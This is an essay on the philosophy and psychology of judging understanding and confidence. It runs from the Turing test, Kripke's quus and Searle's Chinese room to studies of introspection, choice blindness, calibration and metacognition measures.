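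Turing added that examiners already use something like his test in oral examinations, to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a candidate who has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The candidate explains that "a spring day" wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep giving answers like these.

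This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty about machines but not about people. It doesn't show that the polite convention is true or should extend to machines. One can reject Jefferson's demand and still think the oral examination could mislead. The examination is strong evidence because the candidate can't easily prepare for the follow-up questions.

### Plus or quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a much more radical doubt, which extends even to simple sums. Kripke was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, and scholars dispute whether Wittgenstein would have accepted it.

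Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, sets out the example. Suppose a woman has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. (Everyone has some limit of this kind, and 57 just keeps the example small.) She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic asks what makes her so sure that by "+" she has always meant plus. Perhaps she meant quus, which works like this:

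*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Under both rules, 20 and 30 give 50, and 56 and 56 give 112. Every sum she has done fits quus as well as it fits plus. But 68 quus 57 is 5, so if she meant quus, 5 is the answer that agrees with her past use of the sign.

She may reply that she was following a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them all together. But she has applied the word "count" only to fairly small heaps, so the sceptic can invent a deviant version of counting that gives 5 for larger ones. The sceptic can reinterpret any further rule she cites in the same way. She may say instead that she was always disposed to answer 125. Kripke objected that her dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for her to take in during a lifetime, whereas addition covers all numbers. He added that she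 may also be disposed to make mistakes, for instance by forgetting to carry. The sceptic asked which answer would be correct given what she meant, and a disposition determines only what she will say.

The sceptic concludes that no fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. Even an all-knowing observer of her whole past, including her thoughts, would find nothing that settled it. The doubt therefore extends to her own knowledge of what she meant, since she remembers only the same finite set of sums and thoughts.

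The same problem applies to machines. If a calculator displays 5 for 68 + 57, it may have computed quus correctly or computed plus and malfunctioned. The wiring explains why it displayed 5 but doesn't establish which function it was supposed to compute. The designers can say what they intended, but the sceptic will then ask what they meant by "plus". A language model learns to add from a finite number of worked examples, which also fit more than one rule.

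Kripke responded to this doubt by giving up the search for a fact that settles what someone means. He argued that a community is entitled to say that someone means plus when that person's answers agree with its own often enough. Whether or not his response succeeds, the doubt applies equally to models and people, so anyone who uses it to deny that a model has grasped addition must also deny that schoolchildren have.

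Kripke's sceptical argument also doesn't settle what the system will say next. An observer can ask for 68 + 57 and see whether the answer is 125 or 5. Some version of quus will always match addition up to the largest number anyone has tried and differ only beyond it. But observers have good reason to doubt any particular version, since a system that switched rules at some arbitrary number would need something inside it to cause the switch. Kripke's sceptic would answer that simplicity can only help people choose between claims about a fact, and that there is no fact about which rule the system means. That may be right about meaning, but it doesn't make 5 any more likely as the next answer.

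### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it gets its answers. He attacks the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he means the possession of thought or reason, so his argument applies to understanding too.

Block starts with all the conversations that two people could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number. A team of programmers picks out every conversation in which the second speaker always says something sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They record these conversations in a machine. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and prints its second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the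 conversations that begin with those three sentences, chooses one at random and prints its fourth. It continues like this for an hour, and its replies are sensible whatever the interrogator types.

Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. The machine still differs from a two-way radio, which needs someone at the other end to hear each question and think of an answer. The programmers finished their work before the conversation began, so the machine itself has the capacity to respond sensibly. Block concludes that this capacity is not enough for intelligence and that it matters how a system produces its answers. He allows that Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could be intelligent, as long as they didn't work like the table.

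*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block had anticipated one such objection, that a question about this morning's news would expose the machine. The programmers could model it on a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years, and nobody would call Crusoe unintelligent.

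### Why such a table could not exist

The table would be impossibly large. Suppose an interrogator can choose among only a million inputs at each turn. The table needs 10^6 entries to cover the first turn, 10^12 for the second and (10^6)^20 = 10^120 for the twentieth. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so storing one entry per atom would take about 10^40 universes. Block himself roughly estimates 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation.

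Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample can refute such a claim. This seems right, but someone judging an actual system needs to know only what physically possible systems can do.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculates how long a Turing Test must last to rule out memorisation. He puts the storage capacity of the universe at no more than 10^200 bits, a generous limit, since later physics suggests about 10^120. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so there are about 2^670 different passages of 670 characters, which is more than 10^200. A passage of that length is about 140 words and takes less than a minute to say. No table that fits in the universe could therefore hold a reply to everything an interrogator might say in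 that minute. If the storage estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, a test of about four minutes would still rule out memorisation.

A smaller table might happen to contain the questions that the interrogator asks. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red region of unknown size. If most of a large number of darts land in the red, the region is probably large. Suppose a system has a general capacity if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations, and passes the test if it does so in three quarters of those we try. A system without the general capacity has at most about a 1 in 500 chance of passing with 100 conversations, and about 1 in 10^27 with 1,000. The calculation assumes that the interrogator picks conversations at random from all possible ones, which no real interrogator does. But it shows how a sample of behaviour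 can support a conclusion about conversations that never took place.

A system that passes must therefore compress and generalise, using the same stored material for many different conversations, including new ones. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) notes that several writers go further. They say that to explain how so compact a program can do so much, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this "extremely interesting" but declines to endorse it. Their argument would mean that a giant table and an efficient program could give exactly the same answers, yet only the program would have a mind, because it was efficient.

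Compactness is more plausibly a clue to understanding than understanding itself. If a system is far too small to be a lookup table, something else must be producing its answers, but that might be a collection of tricks. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code, replied to any mention of a father by asking what else came to mind about the user's father. It was convincing enough that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block suspects that tricks like these, combined with a smaller table, could do as well as most people would in a long and tedious test.

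Block also imagines a computer that calculates the movements of all the particles in a person's body to produce that person's answers. It would not need a table that grows explosively with the length of the conversation, but he thinks it would still not be intelligent. This conclusion is much less obvious than it was for the table, since the calculation would reproduce every process in the person's brain. Block later told Shieber that a similar claim, about a robot that simulates a person's psychology, went too far. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's objection, and he leaves open whether another argument might show that passing the test is insufficient for intelligence.

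The size argument also works only if the questions are open-ended. A table of answers to an exam with a thousand published questions would fit on a memory stick. A language model's training text might contain 100 trillion (10^14) words. That could include almost every common question, but only a tiny fraction of the 10^120 conversations in the example. Stored text could therefore supply a model's answer to a familiar question, but not its ability to sustain a long, unpredictable conversation.

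### Searle's room and three replies

Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that no program could be sufficient for understanding, whether it is a giant table or something much cleverer. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, readers will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could do the same because it contained general information about restaurants, and some researchers said that it understood the story.

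Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules to work out which symbols to hand back in response to the third batch. Without his knowledge, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions", and they call the symbols he hands back "answers". In time, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and to the people outside, both sets of answers look equally good. But he understands the English stories and not the Chinese ones, even though for the Chinese he does everything that a computer running the rules as a program would do. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

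The best-known objection to Searle's argument, the systems reply, is that the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Since the system would then be just a part of him, Searle says, it wouldn't understand either.

The man's ignorance doesn't show that the system lacks understanding, because a part of a person can do something that the person doesn't know how to do. Someone's visual system can work out how far away a cup is from the difference between the images in the two eyes, even if that person knows no geometry. Searle also warns that the systems reply would imply that stomachs understand, since one can describe a stomach as processing information. But a stomach can't answer questions about a story, and supporters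 of the reply can require both that ability and a suitable inner organisation. Searle has a stronger objection, that supporters of the reply simply assume that the system understands, and he is right if they offer no further reason.

The example also makes the work seem much simpler than it would be. A language model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token. A man who did one operation per second without stopping would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. Few people can have reliable intuitions about whether such a process, taken as a whole, would amount to understanding, although slowness itself doesn't create understanding.

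The robot reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols are connected to real hamburgers. Searle points out that this concedes that shuffling symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where the camera sends him more Chinese symbols and the symbols he hands back move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know that either is happening. His argument again depends on what the man inside knows. Supporters of the reply can say that a symbol refers to hamburgers because the robot's interactions with hamburgers produce the symbol and guide its use, whether or not any component is aware of this. No single neuron in the student's brain knows that it is helping to think about gravity. But philosophers don't agree on which connections to the world give a symbol its meaning, so the reply depends on a theory that nobody has established.

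The other-minds reply is that people judge each other's understanding by behaviour, so they should accept the same evidence from a computer. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. The distinction is fair, because if understanding requires more than a program, behaviour that is reliable evidence of understanding in people could mislead us about computers. Still, he says that if a robot behaved just like a human over a wide range of situations, it would be rational to attribute mental states to it until we had a reason not to. For him, learning that a program controlled the robot would be such a reason, but it is a good one only if his Chinese room argument succeeds.

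### Is understanding like a storm or like a sum?

Searle also compared simulating a mind to simulating weather. A computer model of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he saw no more reason to think that a computer model of understanding would understand anything.

Some simulations, however, are cases of what they simulate. If a computer simulates a person adding 68 and 57 and gets 125, it has found the sum. A simulated chess player can win a real game. Masley (2026) makes a similar point about words in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*. Before there were machines, only humans and some animals lifted things, but nobody thinks a forklift merely simulates lifting. A computer model of a storm represents moving air and water without containing any, but a computer can find a sum itself, because a sum depends on how the answer is related to the numbers.

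Searle would not accept the example of the sum. He thinks any meaning a computer's symbols seem to have exists only in the minds of the people who program and use it, so an adding machine is something people use to add and doesn't really add itself. But Kripke's sceptic can ask what makes it true that those people mean plus. Searle thinks that brains produce meaning through their causal powers, and he leaves it to science to discover what these are and whether other materials could have them. Until someone identifies these powers, nobody can check whether a machine has them.

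Whether a machine can understand or only simulate understanding depends on what "understanding" means. If a student understands free fall because they can represent how distance depends on time and gravity, and can use this to work out a new case, then a machine that does the same has really worked out the new case. The same is true of confidence, which is an estimate, because a machine that estimates how likely it is to be right has really made that estimate. But if "understanding" means a felt grasp, or a kind of meaning that only living brains can produce, then a computation might simulate understanding without having any, as a weather model simulates rain without producing any.

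Shieber compares faking an illness with faking fluency. A boy can fake an illness to get out of school, because being ill is different from having the symptoms. But if he talked for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say he was only pretending to be fluent. A teacher who asks whether a student understands free fall usually wants to know whether the student can solve new problems, and in that respect understanding is more like fluency than like illness.

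### How much a correct answer should count

Evidence can be strong without being proof. Bayes' rule says how much a result should change an observer's estimate:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. When a system passes a test, the likelihood ratio is the chance that it would pass if it understood, divided by the chance that it would pass if it didn't. A failure has its own ratio, calculated from the chances of failing. Suppose an observer starts at odds of 1 to 4 that a system understands some subject. The figures below are invented.

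| Test | Chance of passing with understanding | Chance of passing without it | Likelihood ratio | Odds after a pass | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 4 | about 27% |
| New | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 16 to 4 | 80% |

A system that understands is slightly less likely to pass the new test, but passing it is much better evidence because a system that doesn't understand is far less likely to pass. Answers a model could have copied from human text are weaker evidence for the same reason. If the system passed a second new test that was just as demanding, the odds that it understands would rise from 4:1 to 64:1, a probability of about 98%. This holds only if the tests are independent, since a second pass adds little if the same shortcut solves both.

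Researchers could estimate the chance of passing with understanding by giving the test to people whose teachers have questioned them for years. They could estimate the chance of passing without it by testing students who have only memorised the textbook, programs that retrieve stored answers, or a language model whose training text omitted the subject. They could also change the wording or numbers in a familiar question and see how far scores fall.

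All these methods require someone to decide beforehand which people or systems understand. That is easy for a stored table and hard for a language model that learned the subject from text. Observers may also underestimate the chance of passing without understanding because they haven't thought of every way to do it. Shieber notes that a "cooked demo" can impress an audience when the questioner has stayed with topics the system handles well. Someone who reads only the transcript can't tell whether this happened, so a published conversation is weaker evidence than a test with one's own questions.

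People also start from different odds. An observer who starts at one in a million needs five independent passes of the new test to reach roughly even odds, because 16^5 is about a million. Someone who starts at zero will stay there whatever the evidence.

Some rival explanations make passing a test at least as likely as the ordinary explanations do, so passing can't count against them. Block's table would pass any test that fits within its time limit, and a version of quus that differs from addition only at some enormous number gives the right answer to every sum anyone will try. Observers instead have to reject the table because it wouldn't fit in the universe, and quus because nothing would explain why the rule changes there.

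A critic who thinks a program could do everything an understanding person does and still not understand in effect sets the likelihood ratio at 1, so that correct behaviour is no evidence of understanding. This view is consistent, but it gives no reason to expect the program to fail at anything. Masley observes that most people who deny that AI can think also infer that it won't discover anything new or cope with unfamiliar cases, which are predictions about behaviour that people can test.

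## How much do people's own reports reveal about their confidence and understanding?

An examiner has only outward evidence of whether the physics student understands free fall. The student seems better placed, because people can introspect, or attend to their own thoughts and feelings instead of inferring them from behaviour. If introspection were reliable, only observers would face the access problem, and they could solve much of it by asking. Psychologists have tested the reliability of introspection by setting up situations in which they know something about a person's choice without relying on that person's report.

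### The reasons people give for their choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered when interviewers asked about it directly.

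Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the process that leads to such a choice, but instead think of a plausible reason for liking stockings, such as the knit or the weave. If so, someone who never took part should be able to give the same reasons. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application for a crisis counsellor. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants read the file, judged the applicant's likeability, sympathy, intelligence and flexibility, and then rated how far each detail had influenced each judgement. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such details would influence their own judgements.

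For judgements of intelligence, participants' reports correlated at 0.94 with the details' true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated at 0.98. For the other three judgements, participants' reports were very inaccurate, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.14, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This is a good standard because it separates what people learn by looking inward from what anyone could work out.

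One weakness of the experiments is that the correlations use averages over many people, which could hide individuals who did know what had influenced them. Critics who reanalysed the job-application data argued that participants had some access to what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

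It is also unclear what the shoppers got wrong. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, imagines three people who each say they chose the rightmost stockings because they were the brightest. Sylvia did choose them because they looked brightest to her, so she is wrong about the stockings but right about her reason. Roberto chose them because of where they lay, and thought of brightness only when asked. Swati thought the interviewer wanted a justification, so she gave a good reason for choosing stockings without trying to describe how she had made her choice. Bortolotti thinks the participants were mostly like Roberto, which is plausible, but we can't establish it from their answers alone.

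*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. Shoppers might know that they compared four pairs of stockings and came to prefer one, without knowing what caused the preference. This limits what the stockings study can prove. Still, people who ask "why did you choose that?" often want to know the cause, which most shoppers could not give.

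Nisbett and Wilson themselves accept that people know a good deal about what is in their minds, including what they are attending to, feeling and planning. People can also report intermediate results of their thinking. The student can truthfully say "I squared the three seconds first" but may have no idea how the formula came to mind, just as most people can't say how they recall their mother's maiden name.

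### Defending choices one did not make

Bortolotti uses "confabulation" to mean sincere explanations not based on the relevant evidence, and argues that people who confabulate about their reasons still know what they chose. In some experiments, however, people have been wrong even about what they chose.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on three trials used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting those they mentioned afterwards. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness. Raters who didn't know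 which photographs had been swapped found the explanations given after a swap just as certain, detailed and emotional as the rest.

Some participants explained their choice by praising features that only the substituted face had, so those features can't have been why they chose the original. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Their reports still contained some information about the real choice.

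Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, got similar results with jam and tea, which suggests that people don't miss the swaps just because they care little about strangers' faces. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters exchanged cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit. In Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, moved some of people's answers about political issues to the opposite side of the scale. In the online version, which about 3,100 people finished, participants let 55% of the altered answers stand.

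Rieznik and colleagues also found that people were less confident in altered answers than in their own, even when they did not ask to change the altered ones. The researchers take this as a sign that people unconsciously detected the changes. That may be right, but the altered answers were always moved near the middle of the scale, and people may be less confident in any moderate answer. The face-to-face experiment gives better evidence that people's original opinions still affect their responses, because the detection rate rose from 14% for the weakest opinions to 40% for the strongest.

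### False feedback and confident reports

In these experiments, people had shown their choice before the experimenter altered it. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, studied a choice with no outward sign. They superimposed a moving face and a turning spiral on a screen and let 30 people decide which to attend to. The two images alternately grew clearer and fainter, so attending to each produced a different pattern of electrical activity in the brain, which electrodes on the scalp recorded. A program used these recordings to estimate which image the person was attending to. It then displayed that image as feedback on 75% of trials and the other image on 25%. Participants knew that the feedback could be false. They reported which image they had attended to and how confident they were.

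After true feedback, 71% of the reports agreed with the program's estimate, compared with 57% after false feedback. False feedback therefore changed what people said about their own attention a few seconds earlier, but did not wholly replace what they remembered. Reports were also more likely to match the estimate when the brain signal strongly favoured one image. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine internal evidence with outside cues, and rely more on the cues when the internal evidence is weak. This would explain why people seldom fail to notice swaps between familiar brands. It is also a partial defence of introspection, since some reports can be well founded even if others rest largely on outside cues.

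After true feedback, 80% of confident reports matched the estimate, compared with 58% of unconfident ones. After false feedback, confident reports matched less often than unconfident ones (46% versus 66%). People given false feedback seem to have been more confident when it had misled them.

Part of this reversal may be an artefact. The program was right only about 78% of the time when the researchers checked it on trials with a known target. If it gets a trial wrong and then displays the "false" image, that is the image the person really attended to, so the person confidently agrees and the experiment counts a correct report as a confident confabulation. Such errors could explain some of the confidence, but they can't explain the drop from 71% to 57%, because the researchers decided which trials would get false feedback independently of what the program detected. However, confident mismatches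 occurred mostly when the brain signal was weak and unsteady, and Rebouillat and colleagues report checks suggesting that the program's errors did not produce that pattern.

The recordings did not solve the access problem either, because to train the program, the researchers told people which image to attend to and trusted them to do it.

### Why people overrate their own understanding

Understanding is partly an ability, and people can't always tell what they are able to do by looking inward. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed how badly people can misjudge their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, including zips and can openers. For four of the items,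 they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Finally they rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of mechanisms such as zips lower after they had tried to explain how they work. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Participants presumably knew as much about the mechanisms as they had a few minutes earlier, but trying to explain them gave participants new evidence of their own understanding, the same evidence an examiner would have asked for.

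Part of the drop may instead come from a change in what people took the question to mean. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "how does this work?" can also be a request for instructions. People who know how to operate a can opener may answer that easier question first, and realise only when they start writing that the experimenter wants to know how the parts interact. The training on the scale should have reduced this confusion, but may not have removed it.

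People may also count knowledge as their own because they could easily get it elsewhere. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* mentions search engines and AI systems as sources that can contribute to this illusion. Under either explanation, a student who says "I understand free fall" is predicting what they could do, and the student or teacher can check that prediction only by having the student try.

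### Inferring confidence from bets

Since reports of confidence mix an internal estimate with other influences, one might look at what people do instead. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed this in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. He measured a belief by how far a person would act on it. He did not think degrees of belief could be strengths of feeling, because "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted".

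Ramsey imagined standing at a crossroads, fairly sure which road is right, and seeing someone across the fields who could tell him. How far he would walk to ask depends on how sure he is. Suppose the right road is worth 100 units more to him than the wrong one. If his confidence is *p*, he loses (1 − *p*) × 100 units on average by not asking. If he would give up at most 10 units to make the detour, then (1 − *p*) × 100 = 10, and his confidence is 90%.

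The usual way to apply this idea is to offer bets, but money is a poor unit. A second thousand dollars may matter less to someone than the first, and some people dislike gambling. Ramsey therefore worked out how to measure a person's values from choices as well. He started with a proposition that the person doesn't care about and would as soon bet on as against, as with a coin toss. Preferences among gambles on this proposition show which pairs of outcomes are equally far apart in value for that person. Once the values are known, suppose that the student is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A if the answer is right and C if it is wrong. Then:

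confidence = (value of B − value of C) / (value of A − value of C)

If the student values B at nine tenths of the way from C to A, their confidence is 0.9. This method doesn't require introspection, and it should work for anyone whose choices are consistent enough.

But a choice depends on both a belief and a rule for acting on it. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out that someone whose choices fit Ramsey's account would fit other accounts equally well. In his example, he replaced each probability *p* with a degree of belief of 9*p* + 1, which runs from 1 to 10, and changed the decision rule so that the choices stayed the same. It is easy to construct accounts that differ in a more interesting way than these two, which may seem to differ only in their units, like Celsius and Fahrenheit.

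Suppose a student will pay up to 81 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if their answer is right, but only 1 cent for a ticket worth a dollar if it is wrong. The student may be 90% sure of being right but so cautious that they value each ticket, in dollars, at the square of its probability of paying out (0.9² = 0.81 and 0.1² = 0.01). Or the student may not be cautious at all, but believe "right" to degree 0.81 and "wrong" to degree 0.01. Those degrees are incoherent because they don't add up to 1, but people's beliefs are often incoherent. No further bet of this kind will show which explanation is correct.

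Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that degrees of belief can't be defined by preferences. They imagined a Buddhist monk who has no preferences and so would never bet, but who could still be surer of some things than of others. In real life, some brain-injured patients understand speech but cannot respond to it, so mental states can exist without behaviour.

These objections to a definition based on bets are convincing, but bets can still be useful evidence. In *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency*, Nagamura, Onishi and colleagues (2025) compared bets with ratings among 204 people. Participants heard a sequence of seven tones, then a second sequence three seconds later, and judged whether the two matched. Before the second sequence, one group rated whether they remembered the first. The other group chose between a safe bet,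 which earned one point for a right answer and lost nothing for a wrong one, and a risky bet, which earned two points for a right answer and lost one for a wrong one. After allowing for how well people did the task, the researchers found that the bets separated later successes from later mistakes better than the ratings did.

But we can infer confidence from the bets only by assuming something about how people bet. Someone whose chance of being right is *p* can expect *p* points from the safe bet and 3*p* − 1 from the risky one, so the risky bet is at least as good whenever *p* is 50% or more. When there are only two possible answers, anyone who picks the likelier one has at least a 50% chance of being right. People who cared only about their average score could therefore have taken the risky bet every time, and their bets would have revealed nothing. The bets were informative because people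 did not simply maximise their average score. They may have disliked losing points, and Nagamura and colleagues had also told them not to stick to one option.

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers can also compare confidence with correctness over many questions. Katyal and Fleming (2024) explain in *The future of metacognition research* that a single self-assessment is hard to interpret. Someone who claims to have a good memory may be right, or may have a poor memory and judge it badly. With many answers, researchers can measure two properties that people often confuse.

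Calibration, again, is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose that three people each answer 100 questions and get 70 right:

| Person | Stated confidence | Answers that are right | Calibrated? | Discriminates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% on all 100 | 70 of 100 | Yes | Not at all |
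| Ben | 60% on 70 answers, 50% on 30 | 70 of 70, and 0 of 30 | No | Perfectly |
| Carla | 90% on 60 answers, 40% on 40 | 54 of 60, and 16 of 40 | Yes | Partly |

Ana is perfectly calibrated but can't tell her right answers from her wrong ones. She could have got her figure from last year's exam results without considering any of the questions. Ben always sounds unsure, but anyone who checks the answers he marks 50% will find every mistake he made. Carla's percentages can be taken at face value, and they also give some idea of what to check. A language model's confidence could likewise be calibrated on average but give no help in judging any particular answer.

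Discrimination requires a cue that varies from one answer to the next. The cue doesn't have to be knowledge of one's own thinking, since Ben might have noticed that the short questions were easier.

### Separating insight from skill

People who do well at a task also tend to find it easier to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because strong evidence helps with both. So researchers who want to measure how well someone judges their own answers have to account for how well that person does at the task.

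They usually start with a measure of performance called *d*′ ("d-prime"). Suppose someone has to say whether each of many lines is long or short. The hit rate is the share of long lines that the person calls long, and the false-alarm rate is the share of short lines that the person wrongly calls long. Then:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, the two positions are about +1 and −1, so *d*′ is about 2.0. Someone who guesses has a *d*′ of zero. A preference for saying "long" raises both rates, so in theory it leaves *d*′ unchanged.

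The second measure, meta-*d*′, comes from the confidence ratings. It is the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need for its confidence to separate right from wrong answers as well as the person's ratings do. An ideal observer's confidence makes full use of the evidence behind each decision. If the person's *d*′ is 2.0 and meta-*d*′ is 1.4, the ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ is 0.7, so some of the information that guided the answers did not reach the ratings. The ratio can also exceed 1, for instance if someone notices a slip just after answering.

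Katyal and Fleming describe this ratio as a gold standard but list problems with it. For example, researchers often adjust a task's difficulty during an experiment to keep everyone's accuracy about the same. This can inflate the ratio, because participants can score well by noticing which trials are harder and lowering their confidence on those, rather than by judging their own thinking.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, used six large existing data sets to test this ratio and 16 other measures of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own cognitive states. To check whether the measures respond to what they should, Rahnev altered a small share of the data, lowering confidence by a point after right answers and raising it by a point after wrong ones. All 17 measures fell. In one data set, altering 6% of the trials reduced the average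 meta-*d*′ from 1.14 to 0.72.

The measures also varied with factors that shouldn't affect them. Meta-*d*′ rose sharply when the task became easier. Dividing it by *d*′ removed most of this effect but overcorrected slightly, so the ratio tended to be lower on easier tasks. The ratio was also somewhat higher when ratings came from the upper end of the confidence scale.

The ratio was least reliable when Rahnev compared the same people on different days. Its reliability was 0.42 with 400 trials a day and 0.23 with 100, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and anything under 0.5 counts as poor. Reliability also depends on how much people differ from each other, so a low figure does not mean that the ratio is mostly noise. It can still be useful for comparing conditions within a group. But a teacher who measured the student's ratio on Monday would know little about what it would be on Friday.

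### Confidence can shift while experience stays the same

Even a good measure of discrimination doesn't show what people are rating. Many researchers have used confidence ratings to find out how clearly someone experiences a picture or sound. In *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in two experiments and analysed data from 204 people.

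On each trial, participants saw a line for half a second. On some trials they then said whether it was longer or shorter than a reference line and whether their confidence was high or low. On others they reproduced its length by stretching a new line with the mouse. They didn't know which task was coming while they looked at the line.

The researchers tried to bias people's judgements in three ways, each with a different group. One group saw lines with arrowheads at the ends, which make a line look longer or shorter than it is (the Müller-Lyer illusion). Another group lost five points for one kind of mistake and only one point for the other. The third group saw three times as many lines of one kind, long or short, as of the other. All three methods changed people's decisions and shifted the length at which they were least confident. But only the arrowheads changed the lengths that people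 reproduced, so the unequal penalties and frequencies had apparently altered confidence without altering what people saw.

If long lines are three times as common, "long" is more likely to be right, and someone who becomes more confident in it is using good evidence. But the payoffs don't affect whether a given answer is right, so participants whose confidence shifted with them were letting the stakes affect their estimate of how likely they were to be right, or at least their report of it.

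All this assumes that the reproduced lengths show what people experienced. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues concede that no measure can establish this with certainty, and that earlier trials can bias reproductions. They argue that if payoffs or base rates had changed what people saw, some other bias would have had to cancel the change exactly, which is unlikely. This is a reasonable inference to the best explanation, but it isn't direct access to experience, because moving a mouse is behaviour, just like pressing a key for "high confidence". A change that made every line look longer, including the one people drew, would not show up in the reproductions. We can judge such a change unlikely from background knowledge about vision, but not by observing anyone's experience.

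### Animals that decline hard trials

Animals can't describe their confidence, so researchers can only infer it from behaviour. In 1995 the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues reported that a dolphin seemed to know when it was unsure. It had learned to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip to an easier trial. The dolphin used the third paddle mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, which it found hardest to classify.

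The dolphin may simply have learned which tones brought fewer rewards, although its behaviour looks like someone saying "I don't know". Suppose that a right answer earns 10 fish, a wrong one earns nothing and declining earns 6. Answering then earns an average of 9 fish for an easy tone that the animal gets right 90% of the time, and 5 for a hard tone that it gets right half the time. An animal can learn from rewards alone to decline the hard tones, as it might learn to avoid a food that makes it sick, without monitoring its own judgement.

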